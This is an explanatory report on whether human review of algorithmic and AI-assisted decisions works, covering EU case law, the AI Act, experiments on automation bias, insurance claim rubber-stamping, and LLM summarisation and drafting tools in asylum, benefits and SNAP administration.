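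The EU's highest court, the CJEU, rejected this argument in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023). It ruled that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. The German court that referred the case had found that banks refused almost every consumer whose score was too low. If the argument had succeeded, nobody would have had to explain the score to her, because Schufa would have made no decision and the lender generally would not know how Schufa had calculated the score.

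Schufa therefore needed one of the exceptions in Article 22 and had to give people meaningful information about the logic behind their scores. The CJEU also read Article 22 as a general prohibition that applies even if nobody invokes it. It left the German court to decide whether German law contained a valid exception, as the National Law Review explains.

Under the ruling, adding a token reviewer at the end of the process does not help a bank that still refuses nearly everyone with a low score. But frequent refusals do not prove that the score caused them, since staff who read the files might have refused the same people anyway. The court's reasoning also relied partly on the score and the loan decision coming from different companies, so it is less clear how far the ruling applies to a single agency that both produces a score and acts on it.

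In February 2025 the court went further in a case about another credit agency, Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It ruled that an explanation must let people understand which of their data the agency used and how, so a complex formula is not enough. The agency might instead tell applicants how the result would have changed if their data had been different. If the agency claims the information is a trade secret, it must give the information to the regulator or a court, which weighs secrecy against the applicant's right to know.

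### Article 14 of the AI Act

The GDPR restricts fully automated decisions, while the EU's AI Act of 2024 is meant to ensure that people can oversee systems effectively. Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used for hiring, lending and public benefits. Makers must design these systems so that overseers can understand their limits, stay alert to automation bias, and disregard or reverse the output. Another article requires organisations using these systems to assign overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither article sets a minimum time for a review.

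An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed these duties, the National Law Review reported that month. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

### Can people do what the law asks?

Green examined 41 laws, guidelines and other official documents for *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*. Twenty of them restricted solely automated decisions, 14 emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and 7 called for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that all three approaches rely on people to catch an algorithm's mistakes, and that most research suggests people do this badly.

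One reason is that agencies usually buy an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. Green thinks checking a prediction is harder than making one unaided. He cites London police using live facial recognition, who judged its matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The studies he reviews found that training can reduce automation bias but not eliminate it.

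He also finds a contradiction in how courts have defended these tools. In 2016 Wisconsin's Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score called COMPAS at sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. But there is no reason to use scores that never change a sentence, and if they do change sentences, the court's reassurance no longer holds.

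Green's other main objection is that oversight rules shift blame to the last person in the chain. Detroit police arrested a Black man because of a facial recognition match that was clearly wrong. The companies behind the system blamed the officers who used it, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work. Yet the chief had acknowledged that the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. The officers could have investigated more carefully, but the department's leaders had chosen to give them an unreliable tool.

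In Kentucky, following a recommendation may have protected judges from blame. A duty of oversight can instead expose officials to blame, because accepting a bad recommendation means they failed to catch it. Blame can also reach senior officials and ministers, as it did in the Robodebt inquiry, but that took a Royal Commission with access to internal documents.

Green does not want agencies to let algorithms decide alone. He proposes that an agency justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and provide evidence that its planned human oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could use the algorithm.

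The case for keeping a human reviewer is stronger now than when Green wrote in 2021. Much of his evidence came from laboratory tasks, although he acknowledged that Allegheny County's call workers had caught many wrong scores. Since then, Dane County's judge and Senegal's tax inspectors appear to have done better than an algorithm, but most bail judges in another American city did worse. The results vary too much to support a general claim that people cannot oversee algorithms.

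They do support Green's demand for evidence from each agency. An article in The Parliament Magazine started from the opposite view, that human oversight can work, but reached a similar conclusion, that the AI Act should require tests of it. It opens with a car accident in the United States. The car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes, long enough for the person supervising it to stop paying attention.

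### Three experiments with a school board

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether Dutch people trust an algorithm too much. Participants imagined that they sat on a school board and had to let one of three new teachers go. For each teacher, they saw a personnel officer's short written evaluation and a score from 1 to 10 for expected future performance. Half were told that the scores came from an algorithm, and half that they came from human consultants.

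The researchers made sure the teacher with the lowest score, a 4, never had the worst written evaluation. Anyone who dismissed her was therefore following the score despite contrary evidence in the evaluations.

| Participants | Followed the score when it came from an algorithm | Followed the score when it came from consultants |
|---|---|---|
| 605 citizens, February 2020 | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| 904 citizens, March 2020 | 10.8% | 9.5% |
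| 1,345 civil servants, February 2021 | 4.8% | 8.6% |

Neither group of citizens clearly favoured the algorithm, and the civil servants trusted it less than they trusted the consultants. The experiments therefore don't support the idea that people defer to a machine more than to an expert.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested whether people follow a score more readily when it fits a stereotype. For some participants, they gave the lowest-scoring teacher a Moroccan surname. In the second group of citizens, 12.3 per cent dismissed her, compared with 8.6 per cent when she had a typical Dutch surname. This evidence is weak, because the difference was statistically significant only on a one-sided test, which looks for an effect in one direction. The difference did not clearly depend on the source of the score.

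Civil servants showed the reverse pattern, dismissing the teacher with the Moroccan surname in 5 per cent of cases and the one with the Dutch surname in 8.3 per cent. The government had resigned over the childcare benefits affair weeks before, and a third of the civil servants mentioned it when asked for an example of a public algorithm. The researchers think the affair had made them more alert to discrimination and more suspicious of algorithms. Some may also have wanted to look unprejudiced, because they received the survey through a panel linked to the government.

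The low rates in the table do not necessarily mean that participants reviewed the scores well. The researchers had told them that the score predicted performance with 95 per cent accuracy. If that were true, most of the participants who rejected the score may have dismissed the wrong teacher. The task was also easier than many real reviews because the contradicting evidence was on the same screen, whereas a caseworker with a backlog may have to open a file and look for it.

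### Hiring and lending with a biased adviser

For a larger test, the European Commission's research centre recruited 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in 2023 (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times. The applicants were real people who had earlier done timed addition or decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if they chose applicants who had done well at the addition or repaid more of the loan.

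About a third of the professionals had no help. Another third received grades from a "fair" AI system that ignored gender and nationality. The rest received grades from a "generic" system that strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the system might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the two systems equally often, but they did not follow either very closely. Even when a system graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose the higher-graded one only about 55 per cent of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the advice. However, the researchers did not test the models on a separate group of applicants, so the advice might have been less valuable for new applicants.

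The AI's influence was weak, but it still changed who got chosen. Without AI, the professionals favoured women. With the fair system this preference disappeared, and with the generic one it turned into a preference for men. The generic system also led them to discriminate against Italians, while the fair one did not remove bias by nationality. The professionals' own preferences affected their choices about as much with AI as without it.

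The professionals did not accept everything the computer proposed, but the biased system still influenced their decisions. They overrode the fair system just as often as the biased one, so correcting bias was not their main reason for overriding the biased system.

Interviews with 13 of the participants suggest that one reason is that they saw their job as representing their employer, and put the company's interests above their own view of fairness when the two conflicted. The interviewees also wanted clearer guidance on when to override the AI. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's own summary, takes up this request and recommends that organisations regularly check the results of AI-assisted decisions.

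### 1.2 seconds per claim

In 2023 ProPublica reported that Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, had built a system that let its doctors reject claims without opening the patient's file, whereas the professionals in the Commission's experiment had to look at the applicants. Many states require a company doctor to review a claim before the insurer rejects it on medical grounds. According to Cigna's internal documents, its doctors rejected more than 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

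At that rate, all 300,000 rejections would have taken about 100 hours of doctors' time, compared with 25,000 hours at five minutes per claim. A former Cigna doctor described the work as "click and submit" and said it took 10 seconds to reject 50 claims, according to Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*.

Cigna replied that it uses the technology to check the codes on standard, low-cost procedures and to pay doctors faster. The Hospitalist reports that the company called a lawsuit by two of its members "highly questionable". A computer may well be able to check such codes reliably, but Cigna did not explain in its reply what a doctor contributes in 1.2 seconds. If the check needs no medical judgement, the doctor's approval serves mainly to meet the legal requirement.

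The reported figures do not show how many of these rejections were wrong. The chair of a congressional committee pointed to another part of Cigna's business, its private plans under Medicare, the public insurance scheme for older people. Members of those plans appealed about one in five refusals to approve a procedure in advance, and about 80 per cent of those appeals succeeded, according to ProPublica. Cigna therefore reversed about 16 per cent of all these refusals. The error rate among the rest is unknown, because most of those patients never appealed, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal.

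Doctors at Cigna rubber-stamped the computer's decisions without opening the files, which the company had made possible when it designed the system. Automation bias is a poor explanation, because a doctor who has not opened a file has seen no evidence that could contradict the computer. More training for the doctors would not have stopped the rubber-stamping.

### Reasons only for disagreement

Officials using a British immigration tool had to do more work to reject its recommendations than to accept them. The Home Office, which runs the immigration system, uses software called IPIC to recommend which cases officials should pursue and what they should do next. Documents that the campaign group Privacy International obtained in 2024 show that officials had to give a written explanation only when they rejected a recommendation.

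Polish job centres had a similar rule, and their caseworkers rarely changed a profile. Such a rule gives a busy official a reason to accept a doubtful recommendation, although this does not prove that the British officials accepted bad ones. For example, if each explanation took three minutes, an official who disagreed with ten of the day's 60 recommendations would have half an hour of extra work, while one who accepted all 60 would have none.

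Green mentions written reasons for overrides as a safeguard that researchers should test. They can help a manager spot careless or prejudiced overrides, but not careless agreement with the software if only overrides need a reason. Asking staff for a short reason whether they agree or override would remove the imbalance, although they might soon start pasting in a standard sentence.

### What made a review real

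The EU's data protection supervisor warns against assuming that a human reviewer has the authority to decide or a workable way to override the system (EDPS (2025) lists both among common mistakes). The cases where people did change outcomes, and those where they could not or rarely did, point to four conditions:

- **Time.** Douglas County's child-protection teams had time to form their own view of a report, while Cigna's doctors had none.
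- **Information.** Allegheny's call workers could check a score against the original records, but Dutch police managers could not check a crime prediction.
- **Authority.** Kentucky's judges were free to refuse a recommendation, whereas Dutch benefits staff had little power to soften the all-or-nothing rule.
- **No penalty for disagreeing.** The suppliers' slider made it easy to depart from a machine's credit limit, while the British and Polish systems made disagreement extra work.

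An organisation can meet all four conditions and still get worse decisions, because a reviewer with the power to correct recommendations can also make good ones worse. Reviewers can learn which recommendations to change only if they find out what happened afterwards. The professionals whom Gaudeul and colleagues interviewed complained that they had no such feedback on their own decisions or the AI's.

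## AI that reads and drafts case files in benefit and asylum offices, 2023–2026

Allegheny County's call workers could catch wrong risk scores because they also had the caller's account and the original records. From 2023, some agencies began working on software that could leave staff reading less of such records. A large language model, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can summarise an interview, answer a question about policy or draft a ruling. A caseworker given a risk score still has to read the file, but a summary can replace some of that reading, and the software then selects which facts the caseworker sees.

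### A fact left out of a summary

In an invented example, an asylum applicant's interview fills 50 pages. On page 9 he says that police arrested him at a protest and released him the next day without charge. On page 41, in answer to a question about his brother, he mentions that police have since come to the family home with a warrant for his arrest. The software's summary reads: "Arrested once at a protest, released after one day without charge." This is accurate but omits the warrant. The caseworker concludes that the police have lost interest in him and refuses his claim. She might have granted it if she had known about the warrant.

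The software recommended nothing, so she had nothing to override, and an override rate would not measure any of its influence. She would also sincerely describe the decision as her own. Page references would help her check what the summary includes, but they would not lead her to the warrant on page 41, which it omits. She could find the warrant by reading the whole transcript, but then the summary would save her little time.

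A tired caseworker working without software might also miss a fact on page 41. To find out whether summaries make decisions worse, a researcher would have to compare how often staff miss important facts with and without summaries.

### The Home Office's asylum pilots

Britain's Home Office tried two such tools between May and December 2024. One summarises interview transcripts, and the other finds and summarises official information about conditions in an applicant's country. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) compares staff who had each tool with staff who did not:

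| | Interview summaries | Policy search |
|---|---|---|
| Cases logged with the tool | 334 | 270 |
| Cases logged without it | 95 | 214 |
| Average time saved per case | 23 minutes | 37 minutes |
| Surveyed users who would keep using it | 65% | 54% |

The 23 minutes saved were 32 per cent of the review time, which implies that reviewing a transcript took about 72 minutes without a summary and 49 with one. These figures are rough because staff logged their own times and the department chose offices because they were available, not because they were typical. The evaluation also does not mention random assignment, so the groups may have differed in more than their use of summaries.

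In the Home Office pilot, technical specialists checked every summary before staff could use it, and removed 9 per cent because they were inaccurate or incomplete. The pilot therefore measured the effect of checked summaries. Without this check, about 90 in every 1,000 summaries given to caseworkers could be faulty. Even with it, 23 per cent of surveyed users were not fully confident in the summaries, though only 26 people answered the survey. Some users complained that the summaries did not show where in the transcript a fact came from. The designers had left out references to keep the pilot simple.

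The evidence on decisions is much more limited. Internal reviewers checked a sample from each group and upheld a similar proportion, but the evaluation gives neither the proportions nor the number of decisions checked. Nobody had two caseworkers decide the same claim, one with a summary and one without, and the evaluation reports nothing about later appeals. The summary pilot was too small to test fully whether outcomes changed for particular groups of applicants. Researchers interviewed 11 staff to find out whether they relied too much on the summaries. None thought a summary had influenced a decision, but they may not have noticed the influence, like the caseworker in the invented example.

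The department says that neither the policy search tool nor the summary tool can replace any part of the decision, and staff who use the search tool must still open the full document. Open Rights Group's *Automating the Hostile Environment* (2026), a critical paper from a digital rights organisation, reports that the search tool was available to all asylum decision-makers by January 2026. That April, the minister responsible, Norris (2026), said in *Asylum*, a written parliamentary answer, that the summary tool was not yet in operational use. Asked about error rates, he repeated the figures from the 2024 pilot.

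According to a legal opinion reported by EIN, an immigration law information service, using the tools may breach duties of procedural fairness, data protection and equality. Open Rights Group expects applicants to use the opinion to challenge decisions, although it is lawyers' advice and not a court ruling.

### When the chatbot is right and when it is wrong

*LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in Los Angeles that measured how staff respond to wrong AI answers, which the Home Office pilots could not measure. The participants were 125 advisers from nonprofit organisations who help people apply for benefits but do not decide their cases. Each answered 45 difficult multiple-choice questions about California's version of the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the main US food-assistance scheme.

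Thirty-one randomly chosen advisers worked alone, and the other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion beside each question. The researchers chose the suggestions in advance, so that the chatbot was right 53 per cent of the time for some advisers and always right for others. Advisers working alone got 49 per cent of answers right, compared with 70 per cent for those with a chatbot.

The average conceals a large loss whenever the chatbot was wrong. This table covers the 35 questions that at least some advisers saw with a wrong suggestion:

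| Questions | Correct with no suggestion | Correct with a right suggestion | Correct with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85% | 30% |
| Medium | 54% | 79% | 22% |
| Hard | 22% | 68% | 13% |
| All 35 | 38% | 73% | 19% |

On easy questions, a correct suggestion raised advisers' accuracy by 10 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 45. A chatbot would therefore have to be right on more than about four in five easy questions to do more good than harm. On hard questions, where wrong suggestions could do less harm, it would have to be right only about one time in six. The real chatbot that inspired the study was right on 85 per cent of all the questions, so it would help a great deal with hard questions but might add little on easy ones. The threshold for easy questions is very rough because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

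The advisers' ratings of the chatbot's accuracy had almost no relation to its real accuracy, and they reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions however accurate it was. As a result, they accepted many wrong answers and rejected many right ones. Balakrishnan's participants had also given a forecasting algorithm a roughly constant weight. On hard questions, even advisers with a fully accurate chatbot got only 65 per cent right. Gosciak and colleagues call this shortfall an "AI underreliance plateau" and suspect that a lack of trust causes it.

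The chatbot did not save time either. A typical question took 37 seconds with a suggestion and 38 without. Advisers could look things up at work but were not supposed to during the test, so the test may exaggerate the harm from wrong answers. The test also gave advisers the relevant facts about each client on screen, so it could not show what happens when software leaves one out.

The developer, Nava, also ran a 14-week pilot with 61 caseworkers at six organisations. The caseworkers tended to use the chatbot less over time, according to Digital Government Hub's *Helping the Helpers*, a summary of the evaluation.

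### Draft questions in Colorado

Software can affect a case file before anyone summarises it by suggesting questions for staff to ask. When a worker and a former employer disagree about why a job ended, Colorado's unemployment caseworkers send them follow-up questions. A worker who briefly mentions unsafe conditions may qualify for benefits if someone asks about them.

For *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) built a tool that suggests topics and drafts questions, which the caseworker can edit. They tested it in a randomised trial with eight caseworkers, using past claims. Each caseworker alternated between weeks with the tool and weeks without it, and the state's quality reviewers compared the questions without knowing who or what had written them.

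The caseworkers' questions were no better with the tool than without it, and drafting them was only 4 seconds faster on average, a difference that could easily be chance. Yet all eight caseworkers called the tool useful, and reviewers preferred the model's unedited questions to those the agency had originally sent in 54 per cent of comparisons, and the originals in 31 per cent. An agency with only the caseworkers' opinions and this comparison would probably have bought the tool. Even without the tool, however, the caseworkers wrote better questions during the trial than the agency had originally sent.

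Magesh and colleagues suggest that the participants were unusually skilled, had no backlog or took more care because of the trial. The tool might therefore help more in an ordinary office, especially with new staff. Two caseworkers who said the tool often gave them new topics did write better questions with it, but they are too few to show who would benefit. The trial measured only the quality of the questions, not their effect on benefit decisions. It also used a small model that could run inside the state's secure system, and a stronger one might do better.

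### Draft rulings in Nevada

Nevada went further and commissioned software to draft decisions on unemployment benefit appeals. These appeals go to a referee, a state employee who hears both sides and writes a ruling. The state began working with Google on the system in September 2023, after the pandemic had left it with a large backlog. According to Route Fifty's *Nevada turns to AI to speed up unemployment appeals* (2025), the software compares a transcript of the online hearing with the law and relevant cases, then recommends a decision for a referee to verify. Gizmodo's *Google’s AI Will Help Decide Whether Unemployed Workers Get Benefits* adds that the software retrieves the law and cases from a database of Nevada unemployment law and past appeals.

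An official first told The Nevada Independent that the software could produce a ruling in five minutes, compared with an average of three hours for staff. By March 2026 the agency said the old process took from 10 minutes to several hours, and estimated that checking the software's draft would add 10 to 30 minutes to the new one (The Nevada Independent's *Nevada will use AI for unemployment appeals. Some lawmakers are skeptical*). On those figures, a complex appeal could still be much faster, but a simple one might take longer than before.

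The contract required the software's decisions to be correct in nine cases out of ten, as judged by state workers. At exactly that rate, 1,000 appeals would produce 100 wrong drafts. If referees caught 70 of them, 30 people or employers would receive a wrong ruling. Nobody has published how many drafts referees correct, so the 70 is only an illustration.

In tests on old appeals, the software also sometimes cited the wrong law and missed information in some of the documents. The agency's director said staff had fixed both problems. A referee can check a citation fairly quickly, but has to know the case file to notice missing information. A referee who also held the hearing would remember some of the evidence, and so would be better able to do this than someone who saw only the draft.

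Some legislators object that the tool can be used without appellants' consent, and one of them, Skip Daly, fears that staff will become comfortable relying on the drafts. *Wrong answers, faster*, an opinion column in The Nevada Independent, says the state has since put the tool into use and criticises the lack of an opt-out. No published results show whether rulings drafted with the tool are more accurate or how they fare in court.

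### Checking food assistance before payment

The federal government has traditionally paid for all SNAP benefits, but under a 2025 law, most states with a payment error rate of 6 per cent or more will have to pay between 5 and 15 per cent of the cost from October 2027. The national error rate was 10.6 per cent in the 2025 fiscal year. It includes underpayments as well as overpayments, and most errors are unintentional, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration says the food stamp program is rife with fraud*.

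Michigan responded with MiCARA, a tool that combines AI with fixed rules to flag inconsistencies in a case before the state pays, such as a wage that does not match a payslip. It uses Google's Vertex AI platform, according to States Newsroom's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). An eligibility specialist remains responsible for the decision.

David Knezek, the department's chief operating officer, told state senators in March 2026 that it had completed 17,500 of these reviews in three months. He also said that about 1,500 case reads had caught more than $150,000 in potential payment errors (Michigan Public's *ACLU of Michigan questions use of AI in assessing SNAP payments*). That is about $100 per case. Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift* gives the same sum for all 17,500 reviews, which would be less than $9 per case. Either way, these are potential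 errors, and the state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) of Michigan asked the state for evidence that the tool works. It also asked whether the tool makes more mistakes with complicated applications or with people whose first language is not English, and whether the state had obtained federal approval. Michele Gilman, a law professor, asked how thoroughly the state had tested the tool and said that reviewers need to understand its limits. Both had particular reason to worry about Michigan, whose MiDAS system had produced false fraud findings a decade earlier.

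Nevada's food-assistance system instead gives benefit decisions a monthly risk score, and staff review the cases where an error seems most likely or would cost the most. Its vendor, SAS (2026), says staff identified $130,000 in monthly overpayments in the first two months. SAS did not report how many cases staff reviewed or any underpayments they found. Nevada has said the system has not caused wrongful denials or delays, but Blake's report includes no data to support this. West Virginia has bought the same software, and Florida has set aside $4 million for a machine-learning system. Seven members of Congress questioned Florida's plan, calling the technology "relatively unproven".

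*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (Chohlas-Wood, 2026) reports a simulation with federal records in which reviews based on risk scores alone cost about seven times as much as reviews that combined scores with AI flags. The combined reviews cost less because staff could use the flags to see where to look in a case, whereas scores only identify which cases to check.

The simulation assumes that 80 per cent of flags are real errors, that checking a flag takes 5 minutes, and that staff correct 80 per cent of the real errors they check. A hundred flags would then take 500 minutes and lead to 64 corrections, or about 8 minutes each. Without flags, staff take 10 minutes to check one part of a case and have a 50 per cent chance of correcting any errors there. If one part in five contained an error, each correction would take about 100 minutes.

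Chohlas-Wood found that flags kept their advantage under a wide range of assumptions, but acknowledged that AI's real effectiveness at this task is largely unproven. The software could not flag income from a job that the applicant never mentioned, because nothing in the file would reveal it. The simulation assumes that reviewers lose only a few minutes to a false flag before dismissing it. But the Los Angeles advisers often failed to reject wrong suggestions, although they were answering policy questions, not checking payslips.

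Suppose a family should receive $300 a month, but a flag wrongly suggests that it earns too much. If a reviewer accepts the flag and refuses the family, the $300 does not count towards the error rate that determines the state's penalty, because the government measures wrongful denials separately. A payment to a family that really does earn too much counts in full. States could therefore reduce their penalties by refusing doubtful cases, and the savings they have announced so far do not show whether any are doing so.
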